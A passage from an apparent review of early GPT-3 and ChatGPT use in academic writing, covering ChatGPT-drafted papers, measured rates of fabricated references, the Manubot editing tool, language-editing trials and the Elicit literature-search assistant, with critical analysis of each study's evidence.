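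It is also a poor guide to how many researchers were using ChatGPT, since most had no reason to list it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) notes that at least some of the credits seemed meant to test the limits of authorship. Publishers soon ruled out crediting ChatGPT as an author.

The *Oncoscience* article was openly an experiment of this kind. Alex Zhavoronkov, chief executive of the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, asked ChatGPT for an "exhaustive research perspective" on why, by the logic of Pascal's wager, taking rapamycin might be better than not taking it. Rapamycin is an immunosuppressive drug that extends the lives of laboratory animals. Zhavoronkov published the answer with a short introduction and discussion.

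Pascal argued that one should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because any nonzero chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite sacrifice. Rapamycin could add only a finite number of years, so whether to take it depends on how likely the benefit is and how serious the harms are. ChatGPT's answer describes the wager and the drug but estimates neither the likelihood of benefit nor the seriousness of the harms, and it doesn't work out whether Pascal's argument applies to rapamycin. It calls the drawbacks "minimal", then lists high cholesterol and an increased risk of diabetes, and concludes that the decision is a personal one.

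The discussion section of Zhavoronkov's article states that ChatGPT had summarised the advantages and disadvantages correctly. He told Stokel-Walker that the journal had the article peer reviewed after he asked its editor to. Osmanovic Thunström had treated a generated "yes" as consent, but when Zhavoronkov asked ChatGPT about co-authorship, it gave several arguments against listing it. He listed it anyway, to set a precedent and because it had written most of the text.

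### A review assembled from abstracts

Ömer Aydın and Enis Karaarslan, engineers at Turkish universities, used ChatGPT within weeks of its release to help write *OpenAI ChatGPT Generated Literature Review* (2022), a review of digital twins in healthcare. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical object, or here of a patient or hospital, that is kept up to date with measurements. Aydın and Karaarslan searched Google Scholar for papers from 2020 to 2022 and had ChatGPT paraphrase the abstracts. They also had it write two general sections in answer to questions, and wrote the introduction, methods and conclusions themselves.

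The humans found the papers, so the review did not depend on ChatGPT for its references. However, most paragraphs restate a single abstract, with little comparison between studies, and some keep the original authors' point of view. The first paragraph of the literature review contains the words "In this article, we provide an overview of digital twins in healthcare", followed by a proposed architecture and several use cases. Aydın and Karaarslan proposed no architecture, so these words must come from someone else's abstract. The paragraph has no citation.

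The researchers ran the paper through iThenticate, a program that searches for matching text in published work. It found a similarity of 40% for the article, excluding the bibliography. ChatGPT's paraphrases of abstracts matched heavily, its answers to questions much less, and the researchers' own writing hardly at all. They concluded that ChatGPT does not produce original text when it paraphrases. The program only compares wording, so the low match for the answers does not mean that they are true.

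Aydın and Karaarslan planned to judge the review's academic validity once at least 100 journal articles had cited it, by sorting the citations into positive, negative and neutral. This test is doubtful because many authors would probably cite the paper as an early example of writing with ChatGPT, and their citations would not show whether its account of digital twins is correct.

### A vaccine study with unexplained numbers

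In *Can ChatGPT draft a research article?*, Macdonald, Adeloye and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a more complete task. They simulated records for 100,000 health care workers, some of whom had received a fictional vaccine that reduced the risk of hospitalisation with COVID-19. Because they built the vaccine's effect into the data, they knew roughly what a correct analysis should find.

ChatGPT suggested suitable statistical methods and wrote code in the programming language R. The code contained a few mistakes, which ChatGPT corrected when the researchers pointed them out. A researcher also had to tell it that a vaccine takes about 14 days to work. The final analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.86), meaning that vaccinated people entered hospital at about half the rate of unvaccinated people. This agreed with the simulation.

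Macdonald and colleagues told ChatGPT this result and had it draft the paper. They warn readers about its references, which were unreliable. For example, ChatGPT attributed a 2020 paper on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine to "Baden et al.", but the closest real match they could find was a 2021 paper by Baden and colleagues on Moderna's vaccine, mRNA-1273.

The team does not comment on the numbers in the results section, which are at least as worrying. The draft reports a median age of 40, a workforce that was 60% female, equal numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and 2,500 hospitalisations. None of these figures appears in the prompts printed in the article, though the team also used unprinted prompts and could have supplied them there.

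A rough calculation suggests otherwise. The standard error of a log hazard ratio is about √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of hospitalisations in the two groups. If the groups were equal in size and had similar follow-up, 2,500 hospitalisations and a hazard ratio of 0.48 would mean about 811 hospitalisations among the vaccinated and 1,689 among the unvaccinated. The confidence interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.52. The much wider interval the researchers obtained corresponds to only about 55 hospitalisations.

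The methods section has similar problems. It describes the data as simulated but also as collected from electronic health records. It restricts the study to workers aged 18 or older, but the nine sample rows the researchers printed include people aged 8 and 16. The hazard ratio was correct, so an author who checked only that could have missed these problems.

### False references and a false mechanism

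In early 2023 the medical journal *Cureus* invited case reports written with ChatGPT's help. Alkaissi and McFarlane responded with *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT* (2023), in which they tested the model on two topics they were already researching.

The researchers first asked ChatGPT how homocysteine, an amino acid that builds up in some inherited disorders, weakens bone. ChatGPT gave three mechanisms. Two were correct, involving the cells that build bone and the cells that break it down. The third, that homocysteine interferes with a vitamin K-dependent change to the bone protein osteocalcin, was wrong. Lack of vitamin K does affect bone in this way, but homocysteine is not involved in that step.

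When researchers asked ChatGPT for evidence, it supplied five references. None of the titles existed, and the PubMed numbers, which identify papers in the main database of medical literature, all belonged to unrelated papers. One supposed paper on homocysteine and bone had the number of a study of titanium staples in urological surgery. When the researchers asked for more recent references, ChatGPT gave the same list with new years.

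For the second test, the researchers asked ChatGPT for an essay on liver involvement in late-onset Pompe disease, a rare metabolic disorder. They knew of no published report of such a link, but their own unpublished data suggested that one might exist. ChatGPT wrote the essay confidently. It could turn out to be right, but ChatGPT had no evidence to cite for it.

The researchers also found that ChatGPT could turn their notes on each reference into connected prose, provided they had read the literature themselves. It failed to find repeated PubMed numbers in a long text, but a Python program it wrote at their request found them all.

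### What one case can establish

ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane a list of five references that were all false, but five references are too few to show how often this happened. Osmanovic Thunström and Steingrimsson's larger sample also gives an imprecise estimate. Six of its 23 references were invented, which is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 47% if each reference is treated as an independent draw. The real uncertainty is greater, because all the references came from one series of prompts on one topic.

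The share of references that a model invents can vary widely by topic. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, a less studied condition.

Authors can check details that an outsider might miss, as Alkaissi and McFarlane did with osteocalcin. But they have reasons to judge a draft generously, or may stop checking once the main result is right. Macdonald's team knew its own data better than anyone and still published the draft's suspicious numbers without comment. Outside assessors with the data and the cited papers would have checked the drafts better, and blind tests could have shown whether other readers recognised the text as generated.

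The reports are also a poor guide to ordinary use. Several authors set out to demonstrate something about ChatGPT or GPT-3, and journals published the drafts largely because a model had written them. A researcher who wanted a good paper would have edited the text, and one who got a useless draft might have had nothing to publish. The reports don't show how much work the model saved, either. The two hours spent generating the HAL paper do not include the checking a researcher would need to do before relying on the text.

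### Fabricated references since then

In their 2023 paper, Osmanovic Thunström and Steingrimsson predicted that GPT-4 might be much better at citing papers accurately. In the best direct test, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), they found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. GPT-4 was more accurate, as predicted, but still invented far too many references.

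Researchers have since tested newer models on other topics:

| Model | Subject | References checked | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Sleep deprivation | 23 | about 26% |
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | Homocysteine and bone | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 topics | 636, together with GPT-4 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | The same 42 topics | 636, together with GPT-3.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | Three mental disorders | 176 | 20% |
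| ChatGPT-4o mini | Hip fractures | 2,556 | 7.9% |
| ChatGPT-5, web search available | Orthopaedic surgery | 2,736 | 7.1% |

The last two rows come from *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* by Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 and quote the earlier result for 4o mini. They caution against reading the small difference as an improvement, because the prompts and topics differed. They also counted any study missing from PubMed as invented, which may have slightly raised their figure for ChatGPT-5.

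Wrong details were much more common than invented papers. Bernstein and colleagues checked seven details of each reference ChatGPT-5 gave. All seven were correct in only 49% of references, and only 28 of 350 answers had a fully correct reference list. The year was wrong in only 7% of references, though it had been the main error in the sleep review. ChatGPT-5 could search the web, but the researchers did not record when it did, so they could not measure how much searching helped. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found that models with web access still invent references.

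In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 current models generate 375,440 references on computer science topics, then searched databases and the web for closely matching titles. They found no match for 14% of the best model's references and 95% of the worst model's.

Published papers contain far fewer invented references than these tests might suggest, presumably because many authors find their own references or check the model's. But the number is rising. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from computer science conferences and found at least one invalid reference in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that 146,932 non-existent references appeared in papers in four large online collections in 2025.

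Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a similar audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that the audit could not establish the cause of the increase, and that paper mills and weak checks by journals may have contributed alongside AI. He began the work after using a chatbot to polish his own commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references and had checked them all, but the chatbot had added a false one, which the journal's editor noticed before he did.

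## Trials of editing on authors' own manuscripts

Using a model to edit looks safer than using it to draft, because authors already know what their own paragraph should say and can compare the revision with the original. The best-documented trial from before GPT-4 appears in *A publishing infrastructure for AI-assisted academic authoring* (Pividori and Greene, 2023). The two computational biologists describe a tool that sends a manuscript to GPT-3 for revision and report the results of running it on three of their own papers.

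### How the Manubot editor works

Manubot is a platform for writing papers together on GitHub, a website that stores files and records every change to them. Authors write in plain text, and Manubot produces the formatted paper. Pividori and Greene added an editing step:

1. The author chooses which files to revise and which model to use. The default is text-davinci-003.
2. The program splits each file into paragraphs. It leaves captions alone, along with paragraphs of one or two sentences that have fewer than 60 words.
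3. It works out the section from the file name and picks the prompt for that section. The prompt also contains the paper's title and keywords.
4. It sends the prompt and the paragraph to the model, and puts the answer in place of the original. If the request fails, it tries up to five times by default, then keeps the original and adds a note about the error.
5. GitHub displays the changes next to the original text as a "pull request", a proposal that the author can edit, accept or reject.

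The prompts differ because each section has different content. An introduction has many citations, for example, and a methods section may have equations that the revision must preserve. Every prompt includes instructions to use correct grammar and spelling and a clear sentence structure. The prompt for introductions also includes an instruction to keep the citations, and the prompt for methods sections puts more emphasis on technical details.

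### The token budget

The program must reserve room for an answer of unknown length because the context length includes the answer. It estimates the number of tokens in the paragraph by dividing the number of characters by four, then limits the answer to twice that estimate. A paragraph of 1,200 characters is about 300 tokens, so the limit is 600. If the instructions, title and keywords take another 100, the request needs up to 1,000 tokens, a quarter of the 4,000 that text-davinci-003 could handle.

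By the same rule, a passage of n tokens needs 3n + 100 tokens. The longest passage that fits is 1,300 tokens, or about 975 words, which is shorter than many sections of a paper. A whole 6,000-word manuscript would not fit even if no tokens were reserved for the answer. Pividori and Greene concluded that they had to revise one paragraph at a time.

The limit doesn't fully explain why the model received only one paragraph of the text at a time. In the example above, 3,000 tokens are left over, enough for ten neighbouring paragraphs as background. Cost may have been a consideration. Sending a separate prompt with each of 27 paragraphs raises the price of revising a 6,000-word paper from 32 to about 37 cents, in line with the authors' figure of under $0.50 per run for most manuscripts. Including ten extra paragraphs each time would add about $1.60.

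### Three manuscripts and three models

The first manuscript introduced CCC, a new correlation coefficient. The second described PhenoPLIER, a set of methods for genetic studies, and was more complex, with several equations. The third was the preprint about the editing tool itself.

Pividori and Greene ran three models on each manuscript. The cheapest, text-curie-001, gave no acceptable revision of any manuscript, and most of its suggestions did not fit the original text. A trial model made for editing, text-davinci-edit-001, returned no revision of the abstracts and changed little elsewhere. The third, text-davinci-003, gave the best results, and the rest of their findings are about that model.

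The model's most impressive correction was in a methods paragraph of the PhenoPLIER paper. An equation contained γ, the true size of an effect, but the text below it referred to γ̂, the estimate. The authors had overlooked this mismatch, and the model fixed it by changing the symbol in the text. The model also made the tenses in a results paragraph consistent and usually kept citations in Manubot's format, although the prompts did not describe that format.

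The model did worse on abstracts. It cut the PhenoPLIER abstract from ten sentences to three, dropping much of the background and any mention of CRISPR, the gene-editing method used in one of the experiments. In the CCC abstract, it removed the two opening sentences of background and some details of the method, though Pividori and Greene thought it kept the main concepts.

Elsewhere the model added material. One PhenoPLIER paragraph mentioned two statistical models whose equations came later in the paper, and the model added equations to that paragraph. In the preprint about the tool, it added a formula that apparently predicted the cost of a run. It also falsely stated that the language model had been "trained on a corpus of scientific papers from the same field" and that the revised manuscript was "ready for submission". The people who built the tool could see these errors immediately,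 but a co-author who had not worked on it might have accepted both statements.

Correcting the symbol required only information from the paragraph itself, but the unwanted equations resulted from missing information that later paragraphs would have supplied. Reviewing one paragraph at a time therefore works much better for fixing local errors than for judging what a paper has already explained or is about to explain.

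### The invented experiment

The worst revision was of a short paragraph in the PhenoPLIER results. The original described how the authors had used a CRISPR experiment to check whether certain genes might be good drug targets. The revision left out the CRISPR experiment and the names of the genes, described an experiment the authors had never done, and referred readers to a section that did not exist.

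Pividori and Greene suspected that the title and keywords, which were part of every prompt, had influenced the new paragraph. It mentioned two of the keywords, "gene co-expression" and "therapeutic targets", and changed "sets of genes" to "clusters of genes", which is closer to the keyword "clustering". The original paragraph gave the model little to build on, so the model seems to have written something that fitted the paper's general subject.

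This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Pividori and Greene's summary of the original paragraph also mentions therapeutic targets, so that phrase may not have come from the keywords. They do not report a direct test, which would be to revise the paragraph many times with the title and keywords and many times without them, and count the inventions in each case. They also suggest that the paragraph was too short or too disconnected from the surrounding text, and that merging it with the next one might help.

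### How much the trial can show

Pividori and Greene call their assessment subjective. They wrote the manuscripts, built the tool and judged the revisions, and they used the same three manuscripts to improve the prompts. They do not report how many suggested changes they accepted, but they published the full set of changes, so others can check their judgments.

The trial doesn't establish how much time the tool saves, either. Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden report that each manuscript took about five minutes to review. The PhenoPLIER paper had 63 paragraphs in a later test, so five minutes would allow less than five seconds for each. The software may be able to revise a paragraph that quickly, but an author could not properly check the revision.

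### The journal version

Pividori and Greene (2024), in *A publishing infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-assisted academic authoring*, set out their criteria more clearly. They checked whether a revision kept the meaning, important details and formatting, and whether it introduced false information. They also let users write their own prompts. The human assessment still covered the same three manuscripts, revised with text-davinci-003, and found the same successes and failures.

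The main addition was an automated test. Pividori and Greene had a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, revise four manuscripts, two of them by other researchers, which gave 194 pairs of original and revised paragraphs. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo choose the better paragraph in each pair or declare a tie. They repeated each comparison ten times and swapped the order of the paragraphs, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Both models mostly chose the revisions. The clear exceptions were the abstracts of PhenoPLIER and one of the outside papers.

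The authors found these results consistent with their own assessment, but the human and automated assessments measured different things. They told the judges to consider sentence structure, ease of understanding, grammar and spelling, so a fluent paragraph could win on all four even if it described an experiment that never took place. The two assessments also covered revisions by different models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo evaluated its own revisions.

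One sentence in Pividori and Greene's paper changed meaning between the preprint and the journal article. The preprint says that a revised paragraph has fewer sentences "that are slightly longer". The article says that the paragraph itself is "slightly longer", but a few lines later calls it "more concise". They used their tool on the manuscript before submitting it, so the model may have made this change, but a person could have too.

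### Turning rough notes into prose

Oğuz Buruk, a design researcher at Tampere University, used text-davinci-003 in OpenAI's Playground to write *Academic Writing with GPT-3.5* (Buruk, 2023), an April 2023 paper that describes how it was written. Buruk outlined the sections, gave the model notes in various forms and edited its output. An appendix contains the prompts, the outputs and the final text, with the percentage of text that changed at each step.

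| Buruk's name for the method | What Buruk supplied | Text changed by the model in the printed example |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk Stylist | A paragraph typed without regard for style or spelling | 83% |
| Bullet-to-Paragraph | A list of points | 78% |
| Talk Textualizer | A transcript of speech | 84% |
| Research Buddy | A question | No original text to compare |
| Polisher | A finished paragraph | 34% |

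Across the whole paper, the model changed 70% of the text it received, and Buruk then changed 29% of the output. These figures come from a website that compares wording, so they don't distinguish a better synonym from a change in meaning.

In one printed example, Buruk noted that the first method "might be effective" for fluent writers and for people who struggle. The model changed this to "is advantageous", which Buruk softened to "can be advantageous" in the final text. In another example, Buruk said aloud that the method was "almost like having a conversation with ChatGPT". The model wrote that Buruk had used it "to have a conversation with ChatGPT", which turned a comparison into a false statement about the procedure. Buruk reworded the sentence and ran it through the model again.

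Buruk preferred typing or dictating rough text to asking questions or supplying bullet points, because questions and bullet points took several attempts and needed heavy editing to remove unsupported statements. When Buruk asked for a description of GPT-3 based on a technical paper, the summary did not reflect the source, and Buruk had to delete most of it.

The method was slower than Buruk had expected. The raw material for the introduction took about 10 minutes to write and about 90 minutes to revise. The whole paper took around a day and some 500 requests, which cost about $2.50. Preparing the record of changes took another five hours. Buruk felt more motivated and less distracted than usual, but the paper includes no comparison with a similar article written without the model. Buruk left the text less polished than a normal article to show what a day's work could produce.

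### Language editing for non-native English writers

Researchers who write in English as an additional language had the most obvious use for a cheap editor. One GPT-based tool for them, Langsmith, existed before ChatGPT. *Text revision in Scientific Writing Assistance* (2023) reports that it served mainly inexperienced and non-native authors in language processing, and completed their sentences with a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on papers from that field. ChatGPT extended this kind of help to every subject, and some publishers permitted it. The International Conference on Machine Learning, for instance, banned generated text in papers but let authors use language models to edit their own writing.

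Early reports were enthusiastic but included few measurements. *Using ChatGPT for language editing in scientific articles* (Kim, 2023), a short article by a Korean oral surgeon, calls ChatGPT's grammar editing "wonderful" and in some respects better than paid services, but gives no edited passages or scores to support this. Kim also checked four references that ChatGPT supplied on diabetes and bone growth in rats, and all were fake.

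*Exploring the potential and limitations of ChatGPT for academic peer-reviewed writing* (Tai, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) argues that ChatGPT could reduce the disadvantage of writing in a foreign language. It illustrates ChatGPT's editing with a sentence that calls for more government investment in renewable energy to reduce carbon emissions. ChatGPT turned this into three sentences, adding that such investment could create jobs, encourage innovation and improve energy security. The paper presents the result as an improvement in grammar and flow, but the original sentence had no grammatical error, and each new claim would need a source in an academic paper.

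In late 2023, Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues reported a more careful test, still with the free GPT-3.5 version, in *Will ChatGPT’s Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field* (2023). Six researchers with different native languages submitted 17 paragraphs from their own drafts, and Lingard, a writing scholar, assessed the changes. Some were useful, such as splitting a long sentence in two. At least as often, ChatGPT swapped words for synonyms or replaced a plain phrase with a grander one, such as "worldwide" with "on a global scale". Telling it not to change words without a precise reason made little difference.

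ChatGPT also tended to miss the larger problems. In one paragraph, three of the five sentences began with phrases like "There is" or "It is", which made the argument hard to follow, and ChatGPT left all three unchanged. Its explanations were also unreliable. For one sentence, it listed two of its ten changes and left out the best one.

The authors often could not tell whether a change was an improvement. One did not know whether "moreover" and "furthermore" differ in use, and another agreed with only two of nine changes. Authors who are less confident writing in English have more to gain from an editor but are also less likely to notice when a revision changes the meaning. Lingard and colleagues conclude that the optimism about ChatGPT needs tempering. Their sample is small, and Lingard knew which text was ChatGPT's.

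August, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, compared GPT-4o with the free version of Grammarly and a professional copyeditor. All three corrected eight paragraphs from two drafts by Ugandan researchers, and four authors classified the changes. The table covers changes meant to improve readability.

| Editor | Changes | Better | Neutral | Worse |
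|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 51 (61%) | 20 | 12 |
| Human copyeditor | 21 | 19 (90%) | 1 | 1 |
| Grammarly | 5 | 2 (40%) | 3 | 0 |

GPT-4o made more improvements than the copyeditor, but the author would have to find them among 32 changes that did not help. It also removed ten pieces of key information, including citations. Its instructions were to point out unclear passages and leave them unrevised, but it pointed out none, while the copyeditor flagged seven. The copyeditor, however, needed about four hours per paper, and many researchers in low-income countries cannot afford a copyeditor.

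### Controlled comparisons

No controlled trial of editing by GPT models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, seems to exist from before GPT-4's release, although a suitable design was available. In an experiment by the economist Jan Feld and co-authors, 30 economists each judged five papers by PhD students in their original form and five different papers after language editing. The economists rated the edited papers higher and were more likely to accept them for a conference.

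In *Will ChatGPT-4 improve the quality of medical abstracts?*, Gravel, Dion and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier study that had measured whether ChatGPT helped researchers improve abstracts. In October 2023, they asked 24 researchers for abstracts ready to submit to a paediatrics conference, had GPT-4 revise them, and let the researchers use as much of the revision as they wanted in a final version. On average, the researchers rated their original abstracts at 82 out of 100, GPT-4's versions at 65 and their final versions at 90. They found three major and ten minor factual errors in GPT-4's versions, and 18 of the 24 would not have been comfortable submitting them, mostly because important information was missing.

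The gain of 8 points is probably too high, because the researchers knew which version was which. Three members of the study team who did not know which was which rated the final abstracts only 1.1 points higher than the originals. Even that gain may not be due to GPT-4, because all the researchers got a second look at their abstracts and no group revised without GPT-4. The gain in the researchers' ratings was larger among those less comfortable in English (11 points, against 5 for the most comfortable), but with so few people the difference could be chance (p = 0.062).

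A later trial did include a group without AI. Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*, randomly assigned 22 early-career social scientists to work with or without GPT-4. According to Wendering (2025), in *Lessons from an AI Sprint*, the participants spent three days in September 2024 improving their own drafts. Experts rated the papers before and after on six qualities. GPT-4 improved clarity (p = 0.009) and coherence (p = 0.036), but had no significant effect on originality, rigour, depth of analysis or use of the literature. Neither improvement meets the threshold of p < 0.0083 that a strict correction for testing six qualities would require. Participants could use GPT-4 however they liked, so the trial does not isolate the effect of editing.

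University of Waterloo's *Researchers study the role of AI in academic writing* (2025) reported a blind test in which reviewers found human-written abstracts more honest and compelling after AI had paraphrased them. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, instead had researchers edit abstracts written by people or by AI. The source made no difference to whether reviewers accepted the edited abstract. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied such edits further in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* and found that language models could improve abstracts but still struggled with coherence across the whole text. This need not contradict the Mannheim result, because people in that study decided what to do with GPT-4's suggestions.

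Models also tend to follow an editing request more literally than authors do. *ARIES* (2023) compared GPT-4's edits in response to reviewers' comments with the authors' own edits. GPT-4 complied closely with the comment in 94% of cases, and the authors did so in 68%. The authors more often made the more technical edit, and their edits were better when the comment called for new data, which GPT-4 did not have.

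None of these trials measured how often an edit changes what the author meant. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) come closest in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, though they studied student essays, using 86 written in 2021 about self-driving cars. They gave three recent models each essay with an expert's feedback, then compared the models' revisions with those the students had made from the same feedback. The models changed the vocabulary and content much more than the students did. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

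One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". The expert feedback may have encouraged some rewriting, although the models changed emotional language more without it. Research papers contain fewer opinions than these essays, but a reversed comparison or a missing "perhaps" would matter at least as much in a results section.

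## A literature search tool built on GPT-3

Elicit, a website that the non-profit Ought built on GPT-3, was the main research tool before ChatGPT that used a language model to summarize search results. Byun and Stuhlmüller describe it as the only research assistant of its time to use a large pretrained language model. The papers come from a database, not from the model, but mistakes in the summaries are harder for a reader to notice than mistakes in an edit are for an author, because the reader has usually not read the papers.

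### From forecasting to literature review

Elicit was first meant for forecasters, people who estimate the probability of future events. In December 2020, *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, a post by jungofthewon on the forum LessWrong, invited readers to try a version that let them define their own tasks, called actions, for GPT-3. The literature search tool followed in 2021.

Ought had eight staff in April 2022 and was funded by grants from Open Philanthropy, the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors concerned about the risks of AI. That concern partly explains the tool's design. Ought wanted to show that a system made of small steps, each of which a person can inspect, could compete with a single model trained to produce answers that people rate highly. Literature review suited this approach because researchers already divide it into searching, sorting, summarising and extracting.

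### One question, step by step

Ought (2022) described how the software worked on 25 April 2022. For the question "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?", which Byun and Stuhlmüller use as an example, the steps would be:

1. The program removes common words such as "the" and "and", and sends the remaining keywords to Semantic Scholar. It gets back the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results.
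2. Babbage, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, ranks these papers by their relevance to the question. T5, a Google model that Ought had fine-tuned, ranks them again, and the program keeps the top eight.
3. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, writes one sentence per paper on what the abstract implies about the question. Ought had fine-tuned it on roughly 2,000 examples.
4. Other versions of GPT-3 fill in the columns of a table, such as the population studied, the intervention, the outcome and the number of participants. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, another fine-tuned Davinci model labels each paper "yes" or "no".
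5. The user stars the most useful papers and asks for more like them. The program then collects the papers they cite and the papers that cite them.

Users could also add a column with their own question. For some columns, the prompt told GPT-3 to use only the excerpt provided and to report when the answer was missing.

Semantic Scholar supplied the papers, citation links and bibliographic details. A program much simpler than GPT-3 identified randomised controlled trials by looking only at which words a text contained.

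In April 2022, only the ranking step of Elicit's search was semantic, meaning that it could recognize the same idea in different words. Byun and Stuhlmüller use the term for the search as a whole. GPT-3 ranked only the 1,000 results of a keyword search, so Elicit missed papers that shared too few keywords with the question. Ought planned to replace the keyword search with one that compares numerical representations of meaning.

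### Real papers, unreliable summaries

This design prevents most fabricated references because the program copies each title, author and year from Semantic Scholar's records instead of having GPT-3 write them. A user who asks GPT-3 the same question directly gets a fluent answer but no source records to check it against.

GPT-3 writes the summaries, though, so a false summary can appear next to a real paper. The link to the paper may make the summary more convincing, at least to users who don't open it. Ought warned that Elicit could miss the nuance of a paper or get wrong what a number referred to. It had also renamed the column of one-sentence summaries from "Answer to your question" to "Takeaway from abstract", because the old name sounded too strong.

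Ought advised users to treat the generated content as "around 80-90% accurate", but did not explain how it arrived at this range. If each summary has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, all eight summaries in a table will be right 43% of the time, or 17% if each has an 80% chance. Each extra column adds eight more entries that could be wrong.

The only other early accuracy figure also came from a company with an interest in the result. According to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT-3 for your application* (2021), fine-tuning made Elicit's summaries 17% more accurate and 24% easier to understand than prompting alone. The announcement does not give the scores behind these percentages or the number of summaries tested.

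Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried Elicit on several subjects in February 2022. In *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for academic discovery* (2022), he reports that it gave decent answers about the fatality rate of COVID-19 and that the custom columns impressed him most. But when he asked about the sensitivity of rapid antigen tests, one row gave the false negative rate instead. Sensitivity and the false negative rate add up to 100%, so a reader who didn't notice the error would mistake a good test for a very bad one.

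Tay also added a column for the country of each study on minimum wages and unemployment. Elicit, which then worked only from abstracts, left out the country for three American studies whose abstracts did not name it. It had described the population of one of these studies as poorer working Americans, but did not use that to fill in the country.

Researchers who used Elicit regularly seem to have valued it mainly for finding papers. Joel Chan, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Maryland, said in *Could AI help you to write your next paper?* that it worked well when he did not know the right search terms. Gustav Nilsonne, a neuroscientist at the Karolinska Institute, used it to find data for pooled analyses, and it suggested papers that his other searches had missed. A wrong summary does little harm in these uses if the researcher then reads the paper.

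Elicit did not judge the quality of studies, and summarised bad ones in the same way as good ones. It did show citation counts and sample sizes, and it used GPT-3 to help select passages from other papers that seemed to criticise a study's methods.

### Answers from full papers

By January 2023, Elicit could answer questions from the full text of a paper. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tested how well it did this and tried to improve it. They worked at Ought, which developed Elicit, but their results were unflattering enough to be credible.

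Elicit's method used a ranking model to pick the paragraph most relevant to the question, then text-davinci-002 to answer from that paragraph alone. The team compared the answers with those of human readers, looked for the step that had failed, changed it and tested again. The table shows accuracy on papers the team had set aside for the final test.

| Task | Sample size | Elicit's method | Revised method |
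|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Most of the original errors were omissions. Elicit's method got 14 trials wrong in the first task, each time by missing a placebo. The ranking model had not picked the paragraph that described the placebo most clearly, so text-davinci-002 never received it.

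The same problem was clearer in the adherence task, which asked how well participants kept to the treatment. The papers gave this information for only 56 of the 135 groups, and Elicit's method wrongly answered "not mentioned" for 51 of those. Always answering "not mentioned" would have been right for the other 79 groups, or 59% of the total, compared with 53% for Elicit's method. Elicit's "not mentioned" was therefore not reliable evidence that a paper lacked the information.

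For most tasks, Reppert and colleagues improved the choice of paragraphs by using the language model itself. They gave text-davinci-002 the question and one paragraph, followed by the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". They then calculated how probable the model found that sentence:

exp[(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens of the sentence, and each probability also depends on the question and the paragraph. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a sentence had two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score would be √0.36, or 0.6. A low score means that the model assigns a low probability to the answer "not mentioned", so the paragraph probably contains something useful.

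The revised method kept every paragraph that met a fixed threshold, instead of only the best one. This raised accuracy on adherence from 53% to 61%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 70%, largely because the examples showed how much detail to give. Without them, the model might write only that compliance was good, even when the paper also gave the average daily intake.

The team also wrote a simple program for the placebo task that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It classified 94% of the trials correctly, far more than Elicit's method and nearly as many as the revised method. This suggests that some questions researchers put to GPT-3 did not need a language model. But the program described only 10% of the placebos correctly, and it would have been less useful for adherence, which papers discuss in many ways.

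### Search queries written by ChatGPT

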